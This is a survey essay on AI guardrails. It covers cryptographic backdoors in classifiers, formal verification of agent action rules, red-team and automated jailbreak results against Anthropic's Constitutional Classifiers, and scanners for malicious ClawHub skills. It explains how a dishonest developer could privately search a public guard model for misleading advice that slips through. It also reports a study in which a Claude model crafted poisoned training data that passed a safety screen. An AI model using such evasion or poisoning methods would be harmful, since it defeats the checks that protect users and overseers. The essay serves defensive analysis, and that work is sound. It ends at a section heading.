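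One of their constructions uses digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and clean classifiers disagree is infeasible, so both would get the same score on any benchmark. This guarantee holds against testers who can only submit inputs, but someone who examines the model's internal workings might still find the backdoor.

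Their other construction withstands such an examination, even by someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, both built on randomly chosen features, and not language models like Llama Guard.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the guard model ran on an outside service, so users could only submit inputs to it, and the signature-based backdoor would be enough to fool them. But Meta trained that guard model, Llama Guard, and has no obvious reason to help the developer of a finance agent. The risk is much greater if developers train and publish their own guard models. A model could then have a valid proof and an excellent benchmark score and still contain a backdoor whose key the developer holds.

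There are partial remedies. A trainer could prove that it followed the agreed procedure using random numbers that someone else supplied, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the proof helps less when the trainer also chooses the procedure. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the structure of the correct labels.

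*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat further for attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples installs a hidden rule, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by running the same training procedure, though collecting the examples may be difficult. The result does not cover a trainer who controls the weights or the random numbers, so it offers some reassurance about outsiders who slip bad labels into Meta's data but none about a guard model that the agent's developer trained.

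### Making attacks more expensive

Ball and colleagues conclude that a safeguard needs access to the model's architecture and weights. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) also argues that external guards miss information inside the model. Some newer classifiers do read this information. The theorems show that filters can fail without such access, but they don't prove that filters would work with it. Glukhov and colleagues left filters with this access out of their analysis and expected guarantees for them to be hard to establish. A filter of this kind for the finance agent would require cooperation from the company that runs the language model, and it would still need to recognise false advice.

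Vassilev recommends that organisations constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This practical advice is more useful than the theorem and doesn't depend on it. According to NIST, the aim is to make finding an exploit take more resources than attackers have.

A public guardrail is far from that point. Suppose a dishonest developer pays one cent to write and check each draft, and the drafts pass or fail independently. At a miss rate *m*, finding one that passes costs $0.01/*m* on average. At the 10.6% miss rate that Wu and colleagues measured for YuFeng-XGuard, that is about ten cents. The miss rate would have to be below one in two million for the average cost to exceed the $20,000 in savings that the customer in the Telegram demonstration had available to invest.

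Updates make the search only slightly harder, because the developer can download each new version and search again in private. They work better against outsiders who have to try their prompts on a live system, where the operator can notice them. Limiting the damage works no matter how hard the search is. If the finance agent can place trades, a separate monitor could cap the amount it moves in a day, however convincing its messages are. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce this kind of rule without error if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens.

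## Formal verification of classifiers and agent actions

A developer who advertises a "verified guardrail" may mean something stronger than an attestation that it ran. In software engineering, verifying a program formally means proving that it meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. For a guardrail *g* and a property *φ*, such as "the payment is at most $500", the statement to prove has this form:

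*For every input x, if g allows x, then φ holds for x.*

Unlike a benchmark, a formal proof about a guardrail would cover all inputs, including those no attacker has thought of yet. It requires a property that can be written as a formula and a guardrail simple enough to reason about, and safety classifiers usually meet neither requirement.

### Searching a classifier for holes

Nobody has a formula that separates harmful sentences from harmless ones. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by defining harm in terms of the classifier's internal representation of text. A classifier built on a language model first turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. A short final step, the head, turns that point into a score. Texts with similar meanings tend to have points near one another, so Kezins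 and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts from the public dataset ToxiGen through each classifier and drew a box around the resulting points. They count every point in the box as harmful and check whether the head would flag all of them.

The head multiplies each coordinate *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. It then converts this sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The score always rises with *z*, so the lowest score in the box belongs to the point with the lowest *z*. Each coordinate can take any value between its lower limit *l*ᵢ and its upper limit *u*ᵢ, whatever the others are, which makes it possible to minimise the sum one term at a time:

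*z*ₘᵢₙ = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

If σ(*z*ₘᵢₙ) is above the classifier's threshold, the head provably flags every point in the box. Otherwise, at least one point in the box counts as harmful but is not flagged.

For example, take two dimensions with weights 2 and −1 and *b* = −1, where the first coordinate runs from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 2. The first term is smallest when its coordinate is 1, where it equals 2. The second term has a negative weight, so it is smallest when its coordinate is 2, where it equals −2. Therefore *z*ₘᵢₙ = 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, which gives a score of 0.27. This is below a threshold of 0.5, so the box has a hole at the corner (1, 2).

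The hole matters only if some text falls in it. Suppose all the toxic texts in this example lie on the diagonal from (1, 0) to (2, 2). Everywhere on that line *z* equals 1, so each text scores 0.73 and the classifier catches it, while the hole is in an empty corner of the box. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating each box to line up with the data, which changes no scores. In the example, the rotated box would shrink to the diagonal, and the proof would succeed.

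The study trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. It found holes in all three, whether it used one large box per classifier or smaller boxes around clusters of texts.

This result was inevitable for the large boxes, because a box around all the points has to include the toxic texts that the classifier misses. The lowest scores among the 10,000 toxic texts were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. These holes are real, but they are ordinary misses that anyone could find by running the classifier on the dataset. The Llama classifier had caught all 100 toxic texts in a smaller test, but that result rules out only miss rates above about 3%.

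The boxes also fit the data poorly. In one trial, GPT-2's box contained 83% of the held-out toxic texts, but also at least 44 of 100 harmless ones. Any classifier that correctly passes those harmless texts will leave a "hole" in the box. Llama's box contained only 23% of the held-out toxic texts, so even a successful proof would not have covered the other 77%.

Kezins and colleagues also tried a looser specification. They fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the toxic points and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag, which they call coverage. They calculated it at two thresholds: the one that best balanced false positives and false negatives, and one low enough to catch all 100 toxic test texts.

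| Classifier | Toxic test texts caught | Coverage | Coverage at the low threshold | Harmless test texts flagged at the low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% (same threshold) | 3% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |

Coverage is a measure of the fitted cloud, and it can differ greatly from the share of real toxic texts that the classifier catches. Llama, for example, had a coverage of 80% but caught every toxic text in the test set. BERT's coverage reaches 100% only at a threshold where it also flags more than half of the harmless texts.

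These results cover one kind of harm and classifiers the researchers trained themselves, so they are not evidence that Llama Guard has similar holes. The proof also covers only the classifier's head, so it does not establish which sentences map to points inside a box. Nobody can turn a point back into text, so some holes may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. It would be even harder to verify a classifier for false financial advice than for toxicity, because whether a claim about profits is false depends on the company's accounts as well as the wording.

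### Rules that a program can check exactly

Some rules about actions are much easier to verify. A program can check "no transfer above $500 without approval" by testing whether the amount is at most $500 or the request has approval, and a reader can quickly confirm that the program is right. "The advice is not misleading" can't be checked this way, because advice has no field that records whether it is misleading, and even true statements can mislead. A developer can train a classifier to estimate whether advice is misleading, but no formula defines "misleading" precisely enough to prove the classifier correct.

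Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, investigated how many safety and security requirements can be checked with symbolic guardrails, meaning checks that ordinary program logic carries out without a model's judgment. Of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, 61% stated no requirements and another 24% gave only goals with undefined terms such as "unsafe". Only 9% had requirements precise enough to verify. Hong and colleagues then reviewed the policies of three agents, excluding statements that no agent's behaviour could satisfy.

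| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by symbolic guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Nearly all of the enforceable requirements need only simple checks, such as comparing a customer's identity with the name on a ticket. Hong and colleagues consider 74% a lower bound, because other mechanisms might enforce more. But the share could be much lower for a typical agent, because the policies they studied are unusually precise. Hong and colleagues chose the airline and in-car policies for their verifiable rules, and had an AI model write most of the medical policy with instructions to produce such rules.

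The requirements that were hard to enforce concerned tone, the order of a procedure, common sense and made-up information. For instance, the airline's policy forbids the agent to give information that came from neither the user nor its tools, which is the requirement closest to the finance agent's problem. Hong and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge in such cases, but the judge can make errors, as a classifier does.

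They also ran the agents with and without the symbolic guardrails.

| Agent and model | Runs with a violation, no guardrail | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Tasks completed, with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails prevented every violation of the rules they enforced, and the agents completed more tasks. The airline gains could be due to chance, since that test had only 50 tasks. Task completion may have improved because a blocked agent receives an error message naming the rule and can try a permitted alternative.

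The design guaranteed that there would be no violations, because the same rules blocked actions and defined what counted as a violation. In the medical test, those rules covered only 23 of the 88 in the policy, though Hong and colleagues had set aside 31 of the 88 as out of scope. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used AI models to translate more of the policy into formal rules and replayed the 300 guarded runs. Their rules would have blocked 167 of them. The rules would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record, so they may be too strict for practical use. Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under these rules.

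In other experiments, making agents safer reduced their task performance more. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They describe an experiment in which blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. They rate the evidence for most of the field's main findings, which often rest on a single study, as very uncertain.

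*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles written policies into exact rules for an agent's tool calls. In a simulated bank, the rules reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 79% to 71%. In a simulated workplace chat, tightening one rule stopped all the remaining attacks but reduced task completion from 57% to 14%. Task completion falls sharply where legitimate work resembles an attack. For example, a rule that allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before will also block payment of a genuine bill if the payee appears only in the attached file.

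### A theorem about transfers

A $500 limit on single transfers has an obvious weakness, since an agent can send $300 twice. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, describe a checker that keeps track of earlier actions. In their main example, it records the total sent so far (*o*), the daily limit (*ℓ*) and the agent's privilege level (*p*), which start at 0, 500 and 1. Two conditions must always hold:

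1. *o* ≤ *ℓ*
2. If *ℓ* ≠ 500, then *p* ≥ 10.

The agent must submit each action as a structured request, such as "transfer 300". Fixed code translates the request into logic. A solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, then checks the request against the current state and the rules. The first transfer raises the total to 300 and passes. The second would raise it to 600, which violates the first condition, so the checker blocks it. A request to raise the limit violates the second condition because the agent's privilege level is only 1.

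The theorem is that a system that starts in a permitted state stays in permitted states however many actions the agent attempts. The proof is by induction, and it works because a blocked request leaves the state unchanged and an allowed request leads to a state that has passed the check. In small demonstrations with five language models, the checker blocked every attempt to split transfers or change the limit and allowed every legitimate sequence. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 15 seconds for a language model acting as judge.

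The proof assumes what Wu, Zhang and colleagues call structured intent fidelity, which means that the action carried out matches the request the solver checked and has no side effects outside the model. If a transfer of $300 also incurs a $40 fee, the true total is $340 while the checker records $300, and the theorem no longer applies to the account. The translation must also specify every value that the rules mention. The solver checks only whether the conditions *can* hold together, so if the translation left out the amount, the solver could pick a small one and approve the request.

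The theorem also assumes that nobody can alter the rules and that every action goes through the checker. The second assumption can fail in practice because, as *ActPlane* (2026) points out, checks on tool calls miss actions that an agent's programs take indirectly. *Containment Verification* (2026) offers a related guarantee, but it applies only to a mathematical model of the agent's software, and no proof shows that the running code matches that model in matters such as timing or hardware behaviour.

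### Combining the two kinds of proof

With an exact rule, an attestation can become part of a proof about the action itself:

1. The attestation shows that *g* ran on request *x* and allowed it.
2. A proof about *g* shows that everything it allows satisfies *φ*.
3. Therefore *φ* holds for *x*.

The second step is missing for a safety classifier, but it takes a few lines for a transfer limit. With that step done, a dishonest developer gains nothing by trying thousands of requests on a private copy of the guardrail, because every request that passes complies with the limit.

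The rule's input data must still be genuine. Yu and colleagues' guardrail relies only on tool results and the user's own messages, never on the agent's claims. That is enough to protect against an agent that makes mistakes or follows an attacker's instructions. In Jin and colleagues' system, however, the developer usually relays the messages and could invent an approval, so the customer would have to sign each approval. The running total also needs protection because an enclave loses it on shutdown. For transfers, the simplest solution is often for the customer's bank to enforce the limit, which makes a proof from the developer unnecessary.

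Some factual statements can also be proved this way. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026), a language model answers questions about a table, such as which state has the highest rate of a disease. The system translates the question into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and a trusted tool looks up the values. Lean accepts an answer only if it follows from those values and from predefined rules about what the table's entries mean. When the questions were translated into Lean beforehand, the system answered all 120 test questions correctly, while the same model using the same tools without proofs answered 114 correctly. When the model translated the questions itself, the system answered 84% correctly with Claude Sonnet and 88% with the stronger Claude Opus. Mistranslation caused failures on 3.3% of the questions with Sonnet and 1.7% with Opus. Most of the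 other failures were ambiguous questions or questions the system did not answer.

The finance agent could use such a system to prove that a company's profit, as listed in a certain table, rose by 10%. The proof would not show that the table is accurate or that a customer should buy the shares. Ren's guarantee also does not cover whether the formal statement means the same as the original sentence. A proof in Lean removes errors of deduction, but if the question is mistranslated, the verified answer can still be to a different question. Ren describes the remaining risk in audits that rely on a TEE, including Schnabl and colleagues' design, as "wrong-but-attested".

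### Errors in the specification

Wu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their checker proves only that no action breaks the written rules, and that an agent can exploit whatever the rules omit. Yu and colleagues observed this in their simulated bank. Their guardrail stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before. The guardrail correctly allowed these payments because the policy permitted payments to known payees.

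Translating a policy into rules introduces further errors. Yu and colleagues had a language model extract candidate rules from two written policies, one for an airline and one for a shop. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the shop candidates. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first, but the extracted rule blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the authentication tools.

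A rule can also run correctly but misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the extracted rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations, which showed that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 requests made during successful tasks. After repairs and filtering, the compiled rules cut the share of the agent's record-changing actions that violated the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the share that violated the shop's policy from 30.8% to 6.9%. The remaining violations show that a guardrail can apply its rules exactly even when those rules capture only part of the policy.

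More complicated material is harder to translate. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. In OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem, an AI agent writes machine-checked proofs that open-source software does not crash. It has been applied to 123 libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) object in *Pre-QED* that each proof covers only the way an existing test program happens to use the library. In their example, the test program reads from a data source once, and the proof that this never fails is correct. But a program that reads twice, which the library's rules allow, can run past the end of the data. They conclude that the difficulty has moved from proving something to choosing what to prove. A proof about the wrapper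 in Jin and colleagues' system would likewise have to cover every sequence of messages that an agent could send.

Testing helps with some of these errors, but the tests must come from a source other than the specification. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, built exact checks of agents' actions, compared them with a second, separately written checker on 1,200 cases, and found no disagreements. Zhu notes that both programs followed the same written specification, so their agreement is no evidence that the specification expresses what was intended. For this reason, *ToolGuardian* (2026), which also uses exact rules for agents' tools, recommends test scenarios written by independent authors.

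People can read an exact rule, so a customer or an auditor who sees "total at most $500 a day" can object that it does not restrict who receives the money. But a dishonest developer who writes the specification can choose rules that the intended harm does not break. The finance agent could prove that every trade stayed within its limit while using every trade to buy the developer's own shares, and the customer would have to notice that no rule forbids this.

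## Adversarial tests of secret and public guardrails

No formula defines misleading advice, so the finance agent's guardrail has to be some kind of fallible judge. Testers can learn how well it withstands deliberate attacks only by attacking it, and the result depends on how much they know about the guardrail and how many attempts they get.

### What the attacker knows

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers by how much they know about the defence. A defence-unaware attacker writes jailbreaks for the bare model, unaware that it is defended. A defence-aware attacker knows that a defence is active but not its exact rule. A rule-aware attacker knows the rule and can adapt every attempt to it.

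AlcaTRAz is a guardrail that inserts punctuation marks at certain points in a prompt before the model reads it, which disrupts many known jailbreaks. Reš and colleagues tested it on 33 models with 22 types of attack. A judge model scored each response from 0 (no help with the harmful request) to 10 (full compliance), and the most common score fell from 10 without the defence to 2 with it. The average score for answers to ordinary questions fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35.

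These results are good, but they apply only to attackers who don't know the rule, because the researchers fixed all the attacks in advance. They claim no robustness against an attacker who knows it. The paper prints the learned rule, so any reader could be such an attacker. A developer who publishes a guardrail so that users can check its hash also lets attackers read it.

Knowing a guardrail's rule differs from being able to experiment with it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They distinguish attackers who have a model's weights and can watch its internal calculations from those who see only its scores, or only its final output. A dishonest developer who downloads an open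 guard model is in the first group, because the download includes the weights.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be beaten at all, so they gave the attacker ample computing power and did not try to measure the resources an attack requires. Their 90% figure therefore does not predict how well an attacker with little money or skill would do. They also chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking the defences. Still, the gap between near zero and 90% is a strong reason to ignore any claim of robustness that rests on a fixed list of attacks.

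### Users and developers as attackers

Most published tests imagine a user who attacks a hosted service. The dishonest developer of the finance agent is in a much better position.

| | User attacking a hosted service | Dishonest developer with a public guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the guardrail | Sees whether it blocked a message | Has its code and settings, and often its weights |
| Private tries | None, if the guardrail is secret | As many as the developer can pay for |
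| Control of the agent | Can only send it messages | Writes its instructions |
| Risk of detection or a ban | High after repeated blocked attempts | None while testing; later, only if someone notices the harm |

If a service relies on a public guardrail, a user can practise attacking it in private. This is the main reason companies disclose so little about their own guardrails.

The two attackers also have different goals. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to a long series of questions, and in tests of secret guardrails an attack usually counts as successful only if it gets them. The developer needs only one false answer that a customer will believe. A guardrail could therefore do very well in the published tests and still be easy for the developer to get past.

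Being able to practise against a guardrail in private makes a large difference by itself. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic let a Claude model practise against a safety screen for training data. After enough attempts, it wrote data that passed the screen and still made a small research model misaligned (inclined to behave in ways its developers did not intend). The experiment doesn't show that such data would get through Anthropic's real process, because the researchers deliberately made the contest one-sided, the screen resembled only one of several defences that Anthropic uses, and nobody deployed the resulting models. But it closely matches the situation of the finance agent's developer, who has a private copy of the guardrail and no limit on attempts.

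### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented secret guardrail is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which protect its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after their constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model uses this list to write many harmless and harmful examples, and the classifiers learn from them.

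The system is only partly secret. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method and includes the constitutions from the experiments, but leaves out certain details "to preserve system security". An outsider can read how Anthropic trains the classifiers but can't download them, and so is defence-aware but not rule-aware.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, a practice called red-teaming, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, which is a strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of forbidden questions in a subject. But the prototype refused requests much more often than later versions did. A more practical version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

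Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four later systems:

- an input classifier and an output classifier that work separately, as in the earlier design
- one "exchange" classifier that reads each answer together with the question
- a small exchange classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one
- the final system, in which a probe (a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations) passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier

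Red-teamers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Attacks that worked on all eight | Real traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
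| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Anthropic also ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it would have refused one request in 2,000.

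That refusal rate is much lower than the rates for guard models in public benchmarks. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 11% of safe items in Jin and colleagues' test. The difference is partly because Anthropic's classifiers cover a few subjects that rarely come up in ordinary conversation, while a general safety classifier has to cover insults, crime, medical questions and much else. Fact-checking financial advice is even harder, because nearly everything the agent writes is on the sensitive subject.

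The finance agent's developer would need OpenAI's cooperation to add such a probe. Besides cutting computing costs, a probe can complement an outside classifier. On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe agreed less with an outside classifier than two outside classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with an outside classifier also worked better than combining two outside classifiers, which fits Yang's finding that a second check helps most when it works differently from the first.

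### How much the red-team figures prove

The vulnerability rates are the number of successful strategies per thousand attempts, most of which were presumably steps towards a strategy. An attack that worked on five of the eight questions doesn't count as a success. The rates are therefore not miss rates, and a red-teamer could get several harmful answers without finding a universal jailbreak.

The improvement from one system to the next is also less certain than it looks in the table. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, we would expect 198,000 queries to turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. There would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none, even on the generous assumption that the queries are independent. The exchange and two-stage systems had almost the same rate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe them as equally robust.

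For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave red-teamers practice questions with marking schemes. Those changes should have made the attackers more effective, which makes the later results more impressive. But Anthropic also stopped deducting queries from a limited credit. Red-teamers may therefore have submitted more careless attempts, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries without making the classifier harder to beat.

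Who the attackers are matters more than any of this. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, so the table lists zero. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The table also lists zero for the final system, and it does not show whether equally capable experts would find any there.

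Faults in the surrounding software can also make a good classifier ineffective. During the prototype test, an error let participants receive a little more text after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues caught the error because it had caused what looked like a universal jailbreak in one report. Cunningham and colleagues list the reliability of the surrounding software among their main lessons.

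### Attackers who can try hundreds of thousands of times

In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that its automated attack had defeated a version of Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback the attack received was whether each input was blocked. It took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330.

Before the automated attack, according to UK AISI, more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had fully succeeded against the system only once. So even thousands of hours of human red-teaming can be a poor guide to what an automated attacker will achieve. The automated attack used more than three times as many queries as Anthropic's entire red-team exercise on its final system.

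The $330 figure is misleading because it leaves out months of research. UK AISI withheld key details, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned for so many blocked inputs long before the attack succeeded. The institute had also beaten OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added measures against this attack.

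A dishonest developer with a public guardrail faces none of these obstacles except the need for skill. At 0.42 seconds per check, one ordinary server could run 660,000 texts through Llama Guard in 77 hours, and nobody else would see the blocked ones. Given Llama Guard's miss rate, the developer would rarely need that many, but even a much better public classifier would have to withstand such a search. UK AISI mainly recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of judging each one alone, but this doesn't apply to attempts on a private machine.

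The institute has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested. However, one of its researchers reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the gains to engineering effort, since more capable models were hardly any more resistant. A seven-hour delay is a much greater obstacle for a curious teenager than for a developer who expects to make money from the result.

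### Whether a narrow jailbreak matters

Anthropic judges its classifiers by whether they stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help at many steps, so an attack that works on only one or two questions is of little use. This argument is plausible for weapons.

The US government seems to have taken a stricter view. According to the software developer Simon Willison's weblog (2026), it directed Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a jailbreak that the company described as potentially narrow and not universal. The stricter view is right for financial advice, because a customer can lose $20,000 from a single answer even if the same jailbreak would have failed on other questions.

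Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as one of the delays the company has accepted for the sake of safety. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

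The pause is expensive for Anthropic, which makes the statement easier to believe than most companies' remarks about their own safety. Outsiders know that the filters fell short of a standard, but they can't examine the filters because Anthropic keeps them secret. They will depend largely on Anthropic and the testers it admits to learn when the filters meet the standard.

### Secret or public

Secrecy helps because an attacker who can't download a classifier has to try inputs on the live service, where the operator can notice and respond. UK AISI's attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries partly because its researchers could see only the classifier's verdicts. The institute withheld details of the attack for a similar reason. Both measures reduce the number of people who can carry out an attack, though neither makes one impossible.

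However, users can't check a secret guardrail by trying it on their own examples, or find out if an update has made it worse. Almost all the figures for Constitutional Classifiers come from Anthropic, and customers can't tell whether the version in the paper is the one screening their messages today. Outside researchers also lose the chance to find and report faults, as they have with open scanners for AI models.

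Anthropic takes an approach between full secrecy and full disclosure. It publishes the method, pays outsiders to attack the system and lets government institutes test it. This gives the public much better evidence than a bare assurance would. But the evidence concerns a system that Anthropic runs honestly to guard against misuse by its users. Similar evidence would not help the customers of a small developer who kept a fact-checker secret, because they would need protection from the developer, who knows the secret.

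None of these tests isolates the effect of publishing a guardrail, so they don't show how much secrecy slows an attacker down. Reš and colleagues tested only unaware attackers, and Anthropic's red-teamers never had the weights. Davies reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Openness may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of models come from different developers, who may have put very different amounts of work into safeguards.

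A fair experiment would randomly assign equally skilled attackers to receive either a guardrail's code and weights or only its verdicts. It would also vary the number of tries separately, because publication normally gives attackers both knowledge and unlimited practice. If practice mattered more than knowledge, a developer could publish the guardrail's rules and training method and withhold only what attackers need to run it.

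Practice against a guardrail seems to matter a great deal. UK AISI's researchers knew little about the classifier they attacked, but they had 660,000 attempts. Limiting attempts might therefore protect users even if many details of the guardrail became known.

### A limit on tries

If an independent company kept the finance agent's guardrail and ran an audited private copy in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the developer would have no copy to test drafts on. They would have to submit every draft to the company's system, which could count the rejections and cut the developer off after too many.

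Such a limit on rejections may or may not work, depending on the guardrail's false alarm rate. Llama Guard would reject about 110 of every 1,000 sound answers from an honest agent, so the limit would have to be at least 110. Llama Guard also misses 46% of misleading answers, so a dishonest developer could get more than 90 of them through before reaching 110 rejections. Loki, which blocked 39% of factual answers, would need an even higher limit.

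A limit on tries would work much better with a guard that rejects as little honest traffic as Anthropic's final system. At a rate of 0.05%, an honest agent would expect one rejection in 2,000 answers, so the company could investigate a developer after three rejections. If the guard missed 10% of misleading answers, a developer who submitted three independent drafts would have a 27% chance of getting at least one through. No fact-checker comes near a 0.05% false alarm rate on financial advice, so a limit on tries is currently more promising for narrow and unusual harms than for the one that worries this customer.

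The company would also have to know who its clients are, because a developer who had used up the allowance could register again under another name.

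## Scanners in model and agent-skill marketplaces

Marketplaces for AI models and add-ons provide field evidence of how a check works when its adversary is a developer. They scan what developers upload, and attackers pose as ordinary developers. Anyone can download many of the scanners, so an attacker, like the finance agent's developer, can practise in private before submitting anything. New identities are also easy to create. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, the agent that Jin and colleagues used. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026).

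### How ClawHub checks skills

ClawHub distributes skills. A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with small programs attached, that an agent installs to do a particular task, such as tracking share prices. The main file is mostly prose. The agent follows it using whatever files, passwords and accounts its owner has given it access to, so a skill can do harm without containing any harmful code.

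Attackers began publishing malicious skills early. The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, nearly all of which led users to install a program that steals data. In February 2026, ClawHub began sending every skill to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. The Hacker News reported that ClawHub would approve skills that VirusTotal rated benign, attach warnings to suspicious ones, block malicious ones and rescan all skills daily. OpenClaw's maintainers cautioned that the scanning was "not a silver bullet".

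By the end of May, ClawHub was using three scanners:

- VirusTotal looks for known malware in the bundled files.
- A static analyser searches the text and code for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords, without running anything.
- SkillSpector, made by NVIDIA, combines fixed checks with a language model. It assesses how much power a skill's instructions give the agent and whether the skill's description is open about it.

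An OpenAI model then reads all three results, along with information about the skill's origin and history, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. ClawHub calls this last step ClawScan. A SkillSpector warning doesn't block a skill by itself, according to OpenClaw's announcement.

Few people look at most of these skills. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that listings almost doubled in 91 days, to 65,175 in June, and that 78% had neither a star nor a comment. For most skills, the automated checks are probably the only ones.

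### How much the scanners overlap

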